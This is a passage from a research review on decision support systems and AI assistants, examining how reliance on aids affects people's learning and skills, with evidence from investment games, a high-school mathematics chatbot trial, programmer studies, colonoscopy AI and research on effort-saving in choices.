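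Reliance and learning can also come from the same system. The spreadsheets in Affisco and Chanin's experiment had a mode that imitated a conversation with a production expert. The researchers thought this mode had taught the students something about production, which they did not know well. After the game, the students who had used the spreadsheets also said they would find it harder to do without them than the control teams did. This is weak evidence of dependence, because the control teams had only seen a demonstration and had to imagine using the system, and because students who say they would miss a tool may not do badly without it.

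Barr and Sharda's findings may also depend on the DSS they used. Lilien and colleagues compared two systems that companies had used with great success. One, from ABB Electric, estimated which supplier each customer was likely to choose. It made no recommendation, and people usually ran it only once. The other, from Syntex Laboratories, recommended how to divide the sales force, predicted the profit and let users see what happened if they changed the constraints. The two systems affected people's decision making differently, so a removal test on one would not necessarily predict the result for the other.

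Both systems led to better decisions, but neither made people feel that they had learned more. Lilien and colleagues saw signs that people with a DSS felt they had learned less. This is consistent with a reliance effect, but people are not always good judges of what they have learned, and the experiment did not test what they knew.

A DSS may fail to teach users simply because it wasn't designed to. *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations* argues that many systems do little to help users understand the reasons behind their recommendations. In its experiment, users received feedback on how much better they could do, how to correct their decisions, or both. Users who received both brought their view of the problem closer to the system's model. Either kind of feedback alone had little effect.

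If so, taking away a system without such feedback might reveal only reliance, while taking away a system with it might reveal that users had learned a good deal. But what they learn is only as good as the model. Users who adopt the reasoning of a model that leaves out the competition will ignore the competition too, and may keep doing so after the system is gone.

### Why reliance is not yet harm

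A reliance effect doesn't mean the system has made people worse. In the invented example, the planners gained 15 points while they had the aid and were 1 point behind the control group after they lost it. A firm that expects to keep the aid for ten years has good reason to want the 15-point gain.

The chance of losing the aid can be included in a rough calculation. Suppose the aid is available for a share *p* of the time and its users have to manage alone for the rest. On average, their advantage over people who never had it is:

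*pG* + (1 − *p*)*D*

With *G* = 15 and *D* = −1, this is positive if the aid is available more than one sixteenth of the time, or about 6%. If *D* were −10, the aid would have to be available more than 40% of the time. When *D* is zero or higher, users are never worse off on this measure, however often the system fails.

The calculation gives every point equal weight, which can be a mistake. A hospital may lose its diagnostic system for only a few hours a year, but those may be the hours when it has the most patients. The calculation also holds *D* constant, although people who use a system for years may lose skills they still had after a few weeks.

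A reliance effect is also different from over-reliance. If the aid's recommendations were all correct in round 2, planners who followed every one made no mistakes, but their reliance effect could still be 16 points. Other planners might learn a lot from the aid and keep most of the gain after losing it, yet follow it the one time it was badly wrong. Taking the aid away can't reveal that error, so a researcher has to leave it in place and see what people do when its advice is bad.

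An aid can also become wrong while people are using it. *An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment* notes that decision aids often do better than people, who still rely on them less than they could. But it also warns that relying on an aid leads to poor decisions when conditions have changed and nobody has updated the aid. For example, a planning model based on last year's demand may give excellent advice until a large retailer closes half its shops. Managers who had used the model well will then need to notice that it no longer fits.

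## What happens to people's own ability when support is removed?

People who learn a task with an aid that gives them the answers often do it worse alone than people who learned without the aid. How much worse depends on what the aid does and how people use it. There is less evidence that an aid weakens a skill people already have. The best-known study, of doctors in Poland, found a clear drop in unaided performance but can't show that the aid caused it.

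### How practice turns facts into skill

An aid can prevent learning only if it replaces something that learning needs. In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) explain what that might be using ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's theory of human thinking. ACT-R divides learning a skill into two stages.

In the first stage, people take in facts such as instructions, rules and worked examples. They solve a new problem by comparing it with an example they remember, which is slow and takes concentration. Feedback shows them where the comparison failed, and their understanding of the problem gradually improves.

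In the second stage, practice turns those facts into rules that link a condition to an action. A new production manager may know from a handbook that large retailers order early for the holidays. After two years of making schedules, she sees a small September order from one of them and cuts the November run without rethinking the reasons. Using the rule is faster than reasoning from the facts and frees her attention for other things.

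A planning model can interrupt either stage of learning, taking in the facts or forming rules for acting on them. A manager who accepts the model's figure without looking at the sales data never takes in the facts. If she studies the data but lets the model choose the figure, she may know the facts and still not form the rules, because she has never had to decide what to do about them. A month of planning by hand would probably reveal this second loss, but a written quiz might not.

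### Predictions that disappeared without warning

Bauer and colleagues tested this with 291 people in Great Britain who played an online investment game. In each round, players chose between a risky asset, which paid four units if the market was high and nothing if it was low, and a safe asset, which paid two units either way. Four "experts" gave their opinions on the market. In a good economy, the first expert was right 80% of the time and the second only half the time. In a bad economy, it was the other way round. The economy stayed the same for five rounds, and players didn't learn which kind it was until after the fifth, so they had to work out from the results which expert to follow.

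Everyone played twelve sets of five rounds. During the first six sets, 149 of the players also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The other 142 never saw the predictions. Bauer and colleagues told everyone that the experiment had a second part and that understanding the experts would benefit them, but did not say that the predictions would stop.

| Share of choices that were best for the player | First half | Second half |
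|---|---|---|
| Never saw predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |
| Saw predictions in the first half only | 71.7% | 61.9% |

The predictions raised performance by 11.5 percentage points while players had them. Afterwards, those players did 3.2 points worse than players who had never seen the predictions. This negative development effect means that, like Helen in the earlier example, they learned less than they would have from practice alone. They still did better over the whole experiment, with 66.8% of their choices correct against 62.7% for the players without predictions.

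The players' scores in the first half showed no sign of this. They rose from about 69% to 74%, most likely because the players were following an accurate model more closely rather than learning. Over the same period, they overruled the model less and less often, even when it was wrong.

The gap between the groups was 5 or 6 points in the first two sets after the withdrawal and about 1 point in the last. Bauer and colleagues think the formerly aided players caught up once they had to interpret the experts for themselves. But the players' scores did not rise significantly during the second half, so the evidence for this is weak. Some of the early gap may also have come from the surprise of losing the predictions.

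Bauer and colleagues suspected that "blind" trust in the model prevented learning. They could not assign people to trust it, but the model's first prediction happened to be wrong for about 12% of the aided players, roughly 18 people. These players later overruled the model in 25.9% of rounds, compared with 20.4% for the other aided players, although later predictions were equally accurate for both groups. In the second half, they made the best choice 65.4% of the time, about as often as players who had never had help, while the other aided players did so 61.4% of the time.

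This comparison is clever because the players did not choose whether to see an early error, but it is weak evidence. It depends on 18 people, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100. The true figure is probably higher, because Bauer and colleagues appear to have treated each person's thirty decisions as independent evidence, which they are not.

### A chatbot that answers and one that gives hints

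The prediction in the investment game was a single word that players could accept or ignore. A chatbot can also explain its answer, so users have more chance to learn from it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether students do learn from one in high school mathematics.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, nearly 1,000 students in Turkey took part. During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of the answer. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

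An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students did 48% better in practice with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor. When they later worked without help, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss.

These are percentages of the control group's scores on two different sets of problems, so they can't simply be added or subtracted. They do show that a large gain with an aid need not lead to a large loss once it is removed. GPT Tutor helped students far more during practice and did far less harm. But although its users gained 127% in practice, they did not end up clearly ahead of students who had practised with the textbook.

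Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that some of its answers were flawed and that students copied them without understanding. This suggests that students who copied missed the practice of finding answers themselves and may also have learned wrong methods. GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, gave hints and drew on teachers' input, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection came from making students do the work and how much from keeping them away from mistakes.

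### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults in a situation closer to learning on the job than to doing homework. They recruited 52 people who had programmed in Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

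The quiz asked participants to find errors, read code and answer questions about concepts, but not to write code. It was therefore closer to a direct test of understanding than to a removal test, in which they would have written a third program alone.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than those without it, a gap of about 15 percentage points. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, although its chart shows the higher score at about 65%. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusion.

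The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. This probably understates how much AI helped, because four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program, and their group's average would have been longer if they had been allowed to continue. Everyone with AI finished both programs.

The gap in quiz scores was widest for questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more errors while programming and had to work out how to fix them. According to ACT-R, skill comes from this kind of practice. Finding errors is also the skill they would need to notice faulty code written by an assistant.

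Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
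| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI, while the twelve in the first three averaged about 33%. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so the gap doesn't establish that asking questions protects learning. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

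Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the control group from using AI, much as Affisco and Chanin had with spreadsheets. In the first pilot study, about 35% of that group used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings.

The programmers took the quiz only minutes after programming, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would last. They knew about the quiz in advance, which gave them a reason to learn, but the experimenters also told them to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same fee. People with more time, or a stronger reason to remember what they were doing, might have used the same assistant differently.

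### Learners who lost little or learned something else

In a later experiment, differences between the groups were much harder to find. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 adults to arrange six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points for each request in one group and 0.18 in another.

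In the final phase, all three groups placed objects equally accurately, and all had become faster. People without access to help improved by 1.95 correct placements per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. These differences are consistent with help reducing learning, but they could fairly easily be due to chance.

The groups differed more clearly in speed, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed. In the final phase, people who had been able to buy cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had never had help took 92. In terms of ACT-R, the people who had been able to buy help may have understood the puzzles just as well but had less practice in turning that understanding into rules they could apply quickly.

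Comparing whole groups may understate the effect on people who actually used the help, because 33 of the 82 who could buy it never did. Those who did buy help performed worse afterwards on speed and accuracy combined. But people who find puzzles difficult are likely both to ask for help and to do badly later, so this comparison can't show that the help caused the worse performance. Wu and colleagues tried to account for starting ability with a statistical model. Their results, which are also correlational, linked improvement to how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help, with no separate link to how often they asked.

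The form of help may also matter. Wu and colleagues cite a chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues in which the effects of AI assistance depended on whether it gave players instructions or only directed their attention. In the middle game, Scott Morton's imagined chess computer would have only directed the player's attention.

Bauer and colleagues describe an older experiment by McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) on a knowledge-management system, which stores what an organisation knows and makes it available to people doing a task. They report that the system improved its users' performance and did not stop them from learning facts and rules, but that users acquired different knowledge from people without it. Later in their paper, however, they list the experiment among studies that found skills declining. Both descriptions could be true if users knew more about some things and less about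 those they needed once the system was gone.

People who use decision support may learn one skill in place of another, and a single test score after the support is removed would not show this. A manager with a planning model may have time to telephone customers and so learn whose forecasts are unreliable, while a colleague who plans by hand may learn how to fit two production runs into one week. If the firm then tests both of them on scheduling without the model, the colleague will probably do better, but he may know less about the customers.

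### Experts who stop practising

A beginner can miss out on learning a skill within an hour, while the worry for experts is that they will lose a skill they already have. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave an operator to watch the process and take over if something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has watched for years may control the plant by hand no better than a novice. Taking over in abnormal conditions also requires more skill than running the plant normally.

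Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand and could draw on that experience for some time, but their successors would never have had it. On this account, automation causes existing operators to lose their skills and keeps later operators from learning them.

Users of a decision support system do more than monitor it, but a manager who approves the model's figure each month gets very little practice at making schedules.

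### Doctors before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for skill loss among experienced doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An AI system can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

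Four centres in Poland introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept doing examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared their unaided examinations in the three months or so before the system arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

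| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma without the system's help fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained lower after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. If the system caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

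But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the system, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes that winter. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have been more or less likely than the earlier ones to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients. They also didn't know how long the doctors had spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors had hurried as the clinics got busier.

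Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. At one of them, the rate dropped by 12 percentage points from almost 40%. An unusually high rate over a few months is likely to be partly due to chance, and tends to fall back even without a new system. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The third row of the table gives another reason for caution. If the patients had been as likely to have adenomas as before, and the system helped doctors find them, the detection rate with the system on should have been above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also account for some of the fall in the detection rate in unaided examinations. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the doctors had become worse and the system only partly made up for it. They add that this could have exaggerated the benefits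 of AI in earlier trials, where the doctors working without it were often regular users. The figures fit either explanation, and the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% may be due to chance.

Even if the system did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost an ability. Three months is a short time to forget how to do something they had done for decades. They might have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and kept waiting on days when the system was off. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. If the system were removed permanently, a lapse of attention might soon disappear, while a lost ability would need retraining. In Poland, the system was back in use every few days, so the study could not show which had happened.

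### Replies and later evidence

In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation for the Polish result, which they called "skill reallocation". If a system reliably spots growths, doctors may devote less attention to spotting them and more to exposing the whole surface of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They argue that this shift is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the system is off or wrong.

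There is a small hint of this in the data. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per unaided examination before and after the system arrived. But they found so few in either period that a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. Budzyń and colleagues also did not measure how thoroughly the doctors exposed the bowel. In reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, they described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials with proper control conditions.

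A longer study from Japan, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), found no such fall. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with a detection system and some without. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% beforehand kept improving in their unaided examinations, while the others showed no significant change. This is nearly the reverse of the Polish pattern, in which the centres with the highest rates had the largest falls.

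Three years is a much better test of lasting skill loss than three months. But the doctors were gaining experience throughout, and those who did the unaided examinations also worked with the system. They might have improved more if the hospital had never installed it. So although the study is good evidence that their detection rate did not fall, it is weak evidence that the system did not slow their learning.

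*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, points out that doctors in Okumura and colleagues' study found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in examinations without the system. The letter suggests that the system may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, the study matched patients rather than assigning them at random, so those examined without the system may have been more ill. If the letter's explanation is right, though, the adenoma detection rate is a poor guide to skill, because doctors could keep it high by finding many small growths while missing more dangerous ones.

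### Accountants who lost their software

Unlike the colonoscopy doctors, the accountants studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) lost their system permanently. According to Bauer and colleagues, they worked at an IT services company and used software that automated the accounts and reports for fixed assets (the buildings and equipment that a company keeps for years). Their skills declined while they had the software, but this became apparent only when they lost access to it.

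The case shows how a firm can go for years without knowing what its staff can still do. As long as the reports are correct and arrive on time, managers have no reason to ask whether anyone could prepare them by hand. The software's reliability makes this worse, because a breakdown would expose the problem or give staff some practice.

A case study of one company can't show how common this is. Some of the accountants may also have joined after the software arrived and never learned the procedure. Few firms have test scores from before they introduced a system, which would distinguish these people from colleagues who forgot the procedure.

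Other workplace studies that Bauer and colleagues review had mixed results. Dowling and colleagues (2008) found that auditors who used support systems for a long time had less factual knowledge of their profession, and Axelsen (2012) found that auditors' practical know-how had declined. But Sayed (2006) found no deskilling after an Egyptian organisation introduced a resource planning system. Employees realised that the system would not work properly without their knowledge.

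### Failure to learn, skill loss or no lasting effect

The studies with the best comparisons mostly examine failure to learn rather than skill loss. A researcher can give an aid to a random half of a group of beginners and test everyone an hour later. Testing for skill loss in the same way would mean persuading experienced doctors or accountants to use a system for months or years while similar colleagues worked without it.

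| Study | Who | Compared with | Without the aid | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues | Beginners | People never aided | 3.2 points lower | Failure to learn, perhaps brief |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Students | Students never aided | 17% lower | Failure to learn |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Students | Students never aided | Loss largely avoided | Little or no lasting effect |
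| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers new to a tool | Programmers never aided | About 15 points lower on a quiz | Failure to learn |
| Wu and colleagues | Beginners | People never aided | Equally accurate, slower after cheap help | Slight failure to learn at most |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors | The same doctors earlier | 6 points lower | Possible skill loss |
| Okumura and colleagues | Doctors | The same doctors earlier | No fall | No visible skill loss |
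| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Accountants | No separate group | Skills had declined | Probable skill loss |

McCall, Arnold and Sutton don't fit into any of these categories, because their users seem to have learned something different.

"No lasting effect" can be a disappointing result, because it includes aids that helped a great deal but that people learned nothing from. Shen and Tamkin describe two examples. In one, generative AI helped people with writing tasks such as a welcoming email or a performance review, but the improvement did not carry over to the next tasks they did alone. In the other, consultants without a technical background used AI for data science. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants could do the technical work only while they had it.

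## Why do people lean on an aid, and do they notice?

People rely on an aid partly because it saves them effort, and they often work less instead of putting that effort into a better decision. They are also poor judges of how much the aid helps. In some experiments, users praised an aid that had no effect on their results, while in others they didn't notice that an aid had clearly improved them.

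### Keeping the saved effort

Research on unaided decisions suggested that people sometimes care more about saving effort than about getting the best result. If so, an aid could make a decision easier without improving it. For this reason, Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, doubted early researchers' expectation that managers who could calculate faster would analyse their problems in more depth.

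They studied preferential choice, which means picking the option one likes best from a list. Taylor's *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence on Perceptions of Effort and Accuracy* gives the example of participants who had to choose an apartment as if for themselves. In the invented example below, a woman has scored three apartments from 0 to 10, and rent counts for half of her decision.

| Flat | Rent (50%) | Commute (30%) | Size (20%) | Weighted score |
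|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Park | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Station | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |

The thorough method, called *additive compensatory*, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Park wins because its size and short commute make up for the rent. A shortcut called *elimination by aspects* goes through one feature at a time. She drops every flat that scores below 7 on rent, which removes Park, then any remaining flat that scores below 5 on the commute, which removes North and leaves Station. She has looked at five scores instead of nine and done no arithmetic, but Station scores a full point lower than Park by her own weights.

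In two experiments, Todd and Benbasat asked people to think aloud while they made a choice, and used what they said to measure how much information they considered. In both, people with an aid used no more information than people without one. The amount of information used is an imperfect measure of effort, since someone can think hard about two facts or glance at twenty. But it is a fair test of the assumption that people with an aid will analyse a problem in more depth.

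Todd's 1988 dissertation, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, found that the aid only changed which shortcut people used. When they had ten or twenty options, almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while people without it mostly checked options against a set of minimum standards.

One possible explanation was that the aid gave too little help with thorough methods. Todd therefore changed the aid in a third experiment so that it took more work to eliminate options and less work to use a more thorough method, which was to compare options on every feature and add up the differences. The results suggested that people would use this method if the aid made it easy enough. They had apparently been able to use a thorough method all along but had not found it worth the effort.

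In *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* (1999), Todd and Benbasat applied this idea to the design of decision support systems, arguing that designers could lead users to better methods by changing how much effort each method takes. A designer could restrict what the system allows, or leave every method available and guide users towards the better ones. Taylor quotes the central proposition of their research, that an aid should improve decisions if it makes the more accurate method at least as easy as the shortcut.

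### Does quality count as well?

Critics agree that people try to save effort, but dispute how much decision quality people will give up to do so. Suppose, for example, that the thorough method produces a decision worth 10 points, the shortcut produces one worth 7, and effort subtracts points from both.

| | Thorough: effort | Thorough: net value | Shortcut: effort | Shortcut: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
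| By hand | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Aid that makes both methods easier | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Aid that mainly helps with the thorough method | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

With the aid in the second row, people still do best to use the shortcut. They keep the saving of 2 points of effort, and their decision is still worth 7.

In the third row, the thorough method still takes slightly more effort, so on Todd and Benbasat's account people would stay with the shortcut. Chu and Spires (2000) argue that people weigh effort against quality. If so, people would switch, because one more point of effort gains three points of quality.

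Taylor reports that Chu and Spires' model fits some of Todd and Benbasat's own data better than the original model. Other experiments also suggest that people will work harder to maintain quality. When Bettman and Zins (1979) gave consumers information in an awkward format, they took longer but were just as accurate. Jarvenpaa (1989) found something similar when people used graphs to choose a site for a restaurant.

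Taylor also objects to how Todd and Benbasat measured accuracy. They asked people to choose for themselves, then judged the choice by how closely it matched the weighted method. But an earlier study had found that people thought checking options against minimum standards was more likely to lead to the best choice, so some of Todd and Benbasat's participants may have believed their shortcut was both easier and better. This objection is less damaging to the 1992 result, which was based on how much information people used and didn't require a correct answer. Still, people who believed in their shortcut had no reason to use more information.

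The weaker version of the effort account is therefore more convincing. People try to save effort, but they will do more work when they can see that it makes a worthwhile difference.

### Reliance without misplaced trust

The effort account can explain a reliance effect even when users know exactly how good the aid is. Suppose a production manager knows from experience that her planning model finds better schedules than she does, so she leaves the search to it and uses the free hour to call customers. Most of her schedules are correct. But she no longer compares schedules herself, so she will lose her advantage if the firm takes the model away, as Barr and Sharda suspected might happen.

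Telling this manager that the model is sometimes wrong may not change much, because she already knows. She would be more likely to learn if comparing schedules took less work or if the firm gave her a reason to do it.

People can save effort without making worse decisions. *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments* describes an experiment in a simulated online shop with a program that recommended products. People who used the program searched less and seriously considered fewer products, but the products they considered were better. They would get the same benefit on their next purchase if they still had the program.

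*How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems* (Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of change in how people understand a problem: "shallow learning", which disappears when the support is removed, and "deep learning", which lasts. Kayande and colleagues expect deep learning only when people both make an effort to revise their understanding and have some guidance on how to do so.

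Guidance alone may not be enough because it can remove the need for effort. Kayande and colleagues cite research in which people who could easily turn feedback into instructions followed those instructions without working out the reasons for them. For example, a manager who reads "cut the November run by 500" can do it at once, but if she reads that November sales have fallen for three years, she still has to work out what to do.

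### Novices, experts and the theory of technology dominance

The effort account treats users much alike, but a newcomer and an expert may lean on an aid for different reasons. Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain who relies on aids that contain an expert's knowledge. Williams (2020), in *The Role of Complexity within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance*, describes four conditions in the theory:

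- *Task experience* is how much the user has done this kind of work.
- *Task complexity* is how difficult the work is.
- *Familiarity* is how well the user knows the aid.
- *Cognitive fit* is how closely the aid's way of working matches the user's own.

According to the theory, people with little experience of a task rely on an aid more than experienced people do. An experienced person relies on it heavily only when the task is complex, the aid is familiar, and it approaches the task much as they would. A planner with twenty years in the job might rely on a model to schedule forty products across three factories if he had used it for years and it worked much as he did. He would ignore it for a routine month, or if it approached scheduling in a way he found strange.

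The theory also predicts harm. Novices are the most willing to follow an aid but the least able to notice when its advice doesn't suit the case, so it may lead them to worse decisions. Experts who rely on an aid for years lose skills they no longer practise. Arnold and Sutton feared that a whole profession could eventually stop adding to its knowledge because too few of its members still worked problems out for themselves.

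Williams tested a version of the theory on more than 4,900 transactions from an organisation whose staff used such an aid. Staff were less likely to rely on the aid when the program behind its recommendation was more complex, even though they could not see the program. The program's complexity also affected how experience was related to reliance.

Williams thinks these results support the theory. But the complexity of the aid was not one of Arnold and Sutton's four conditions, so the main result supports an addition to the theory more than the theory itself. The transactions also came from a single organisation that did not assign programs at random. If it used more complex programs for more difficult cases, staff may have rejected the advice because the cases were difficult.

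The evidence for the prediction of skill loss is mixed. The studies of auditors by Dowling and colleagues and by Axelsen fit it, as does the case of the accountants who lost their software, but Sayed's study of the Egyptian organisation doesn't. Arnold and Sutton's own experiment, run with McCall, fits only loosely, because its users learned different things rather than less. Testing the prediction about whole professions would take decades.

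### Believing in an aid that does not help

Users could protect themselves against some of these losses if they could tell what an aid was doing for them. Firms also depend on users' judgement of an aid. According to the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989, people accept a technology when they believe it is useful and easy to use. Later studies of many kinds of software supported this, but people may be wrong about whether a system is useful.

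*User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness* (Davis and Kottemann, 1994) reports two production-planning experiments. The aid offered what-if analysis, which let users type in a plan and see the likely result. Nearly all users believed this helped them, but their performance did not improve.

In a related paper, Kottemann, Davis and Remus described an "illusion of control", a feeling of having more influence over the result than one has. What-if analysis could easily create this feeling. A planner who tries ten plans sees costs fall from the first plan to the best of the ten, and can reasonably say the system helped her find it. But she doesn't see the much cheaper plan she never thought to try, or the plan she would have chosen with pencil and paper.

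What-if analysis can be useful, since the more accurate system in van Bruggen and colleagues' experiment worked this way and clearly helped. The benefit probably depends on how accurate the predictions are and whether users think of good plans to try. Users can't easily judge either from how helpful the system feels.

Saving people effort may also make a tool seem more accurate. In Taylor's own experiment, 72 business students used the same decision tool, but a pop-up message was designed to make some of them feel that it had saved them more effort. The more effort students thought they had saved, the more accurate they thought the tool was. Perceived saving accounted for about 15% of the differences in perceived accuracy. Students who thought they had saved more effort also tended to be more willing to use the tool. The effort they felt they had put in made no significant difference.

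This is weak evidence that feeling relieved of work makes people overrate a tool. Students who liked the tool for some other reason might give it high marks for everything. Taylor also assigned whole classes, not individual students, to the two messages. But if the effect is real, people could rate an aid as accurate just because it was pleasant to use.

### Better decisions that nobody noticed

Lilien and colleagues found the opposite mistake with the ABB and Syntex systems. They asked 112 first-year business students to work in pairs on both companies' problems. For ABB, each pair chose 20 of 88 customers for extra marketing. For Syntex, a drug company, they decided how many sales representatives to employ and how to divide them among seven products. All pairs had the same data in Excel, and some also had the company's model.

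Each case included a plausible but poor suggestion from a manager. The ABB manager suggested pursuing the twenty biggest contracts, and the Syntex manager suggested dividing the sales force as before, although Naprosyn, a popular new drug, seemed to need more representatives.

Because both companies had used their models and recorded the results, Lilien and colleagues could estimate what each recommendation would have earned. Naprosyn had the equivalent of 96.8 representatives and base sales of $214.4 million. Increasing the number to 145 was expected to raise sales by 26%. With a profit margin of 70% and a cost of $63,000 per representative, the expected profit from the drug was:

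$214.4 million × 1.26 × 0.70 − 145 × $63,000 ≈ $180 million

The same calculation with 96.8 representatives and no increase in sales gives about $144 million, so moving away from the existing plan was worth a lot.

In both cases, pairs with a model made clearly better decisions than pairs with only Excel. The scoring was somewhat circular because its estimates were closely tied to the models, so a pair that followed the model would naturally score well. But Syntex's sales over the following three years closely matched the estimates, and the ABB scoring used gains the company had achieved. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from the scoring.

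Users recognised only part of this advantage. Those with the Syntex model rated their satisfaction with their decisions and the usefulness of the software significantly higher than pairs with only Excel did. With the ABB model, neither rating was significantly higher. Both models made the problem seem less complex.

The difference probably arose because only the Syntex model displayed a recommendation and the profit to expect from it. Syntex users may not have been able to tell a good decision from a bad one, and they might have been just as pleased with a large profit figure from a bad model.

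Three senior professors of marketing and management science did no better at noticing the improvement. They scored every recommendation from 1 to 100 without knowing which pairs had used a model, and gave similar scores to both groups. The best predictor of a high score was a long written justification. In the Syntex case, pairs with the model departed more from the old plan, and the professors gave some credit for this. But those pairs also wrote shorter justifications, which cancelled the credit.

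*DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* (Lilien et al., 2004) treats the professors as stand-ins for top management. If they are a fair substitute, a manager who defends a good model's plan in two sentences may impress her director less than a colleague who defends a worse plan in two pages. Unlike the professors, a director will eventually see the sales figures, but not what the other plan would have earned.

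### Why people turn down good aids

Kayande and colleagues suggest that people undervalue a good system when its model of the problem differs from their own. They distinguish between the user's understanding of the market, the system's model of it, and how the market actually works. Suppose a manager believes that the biggest customers deserve the most attention, while the system recommends customers who are undecided between suppliers. If the system is right, following it will bring in more sales. But because the advice conflicts with what the manager believes, she feels uncertain and rates the system lower.

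On this account, users rate a system by how well it matches their own beliefs, so they will reject a good system that contradicts a mistaken belief and may praise a bad one that confirms it. Kayande and colleagues concentrate on the first error because they assume that the system is accurate. A firm that has just bought a system can't assume this, so it shouldn't treat growing satisfaction among its staff as evidence that the system works.

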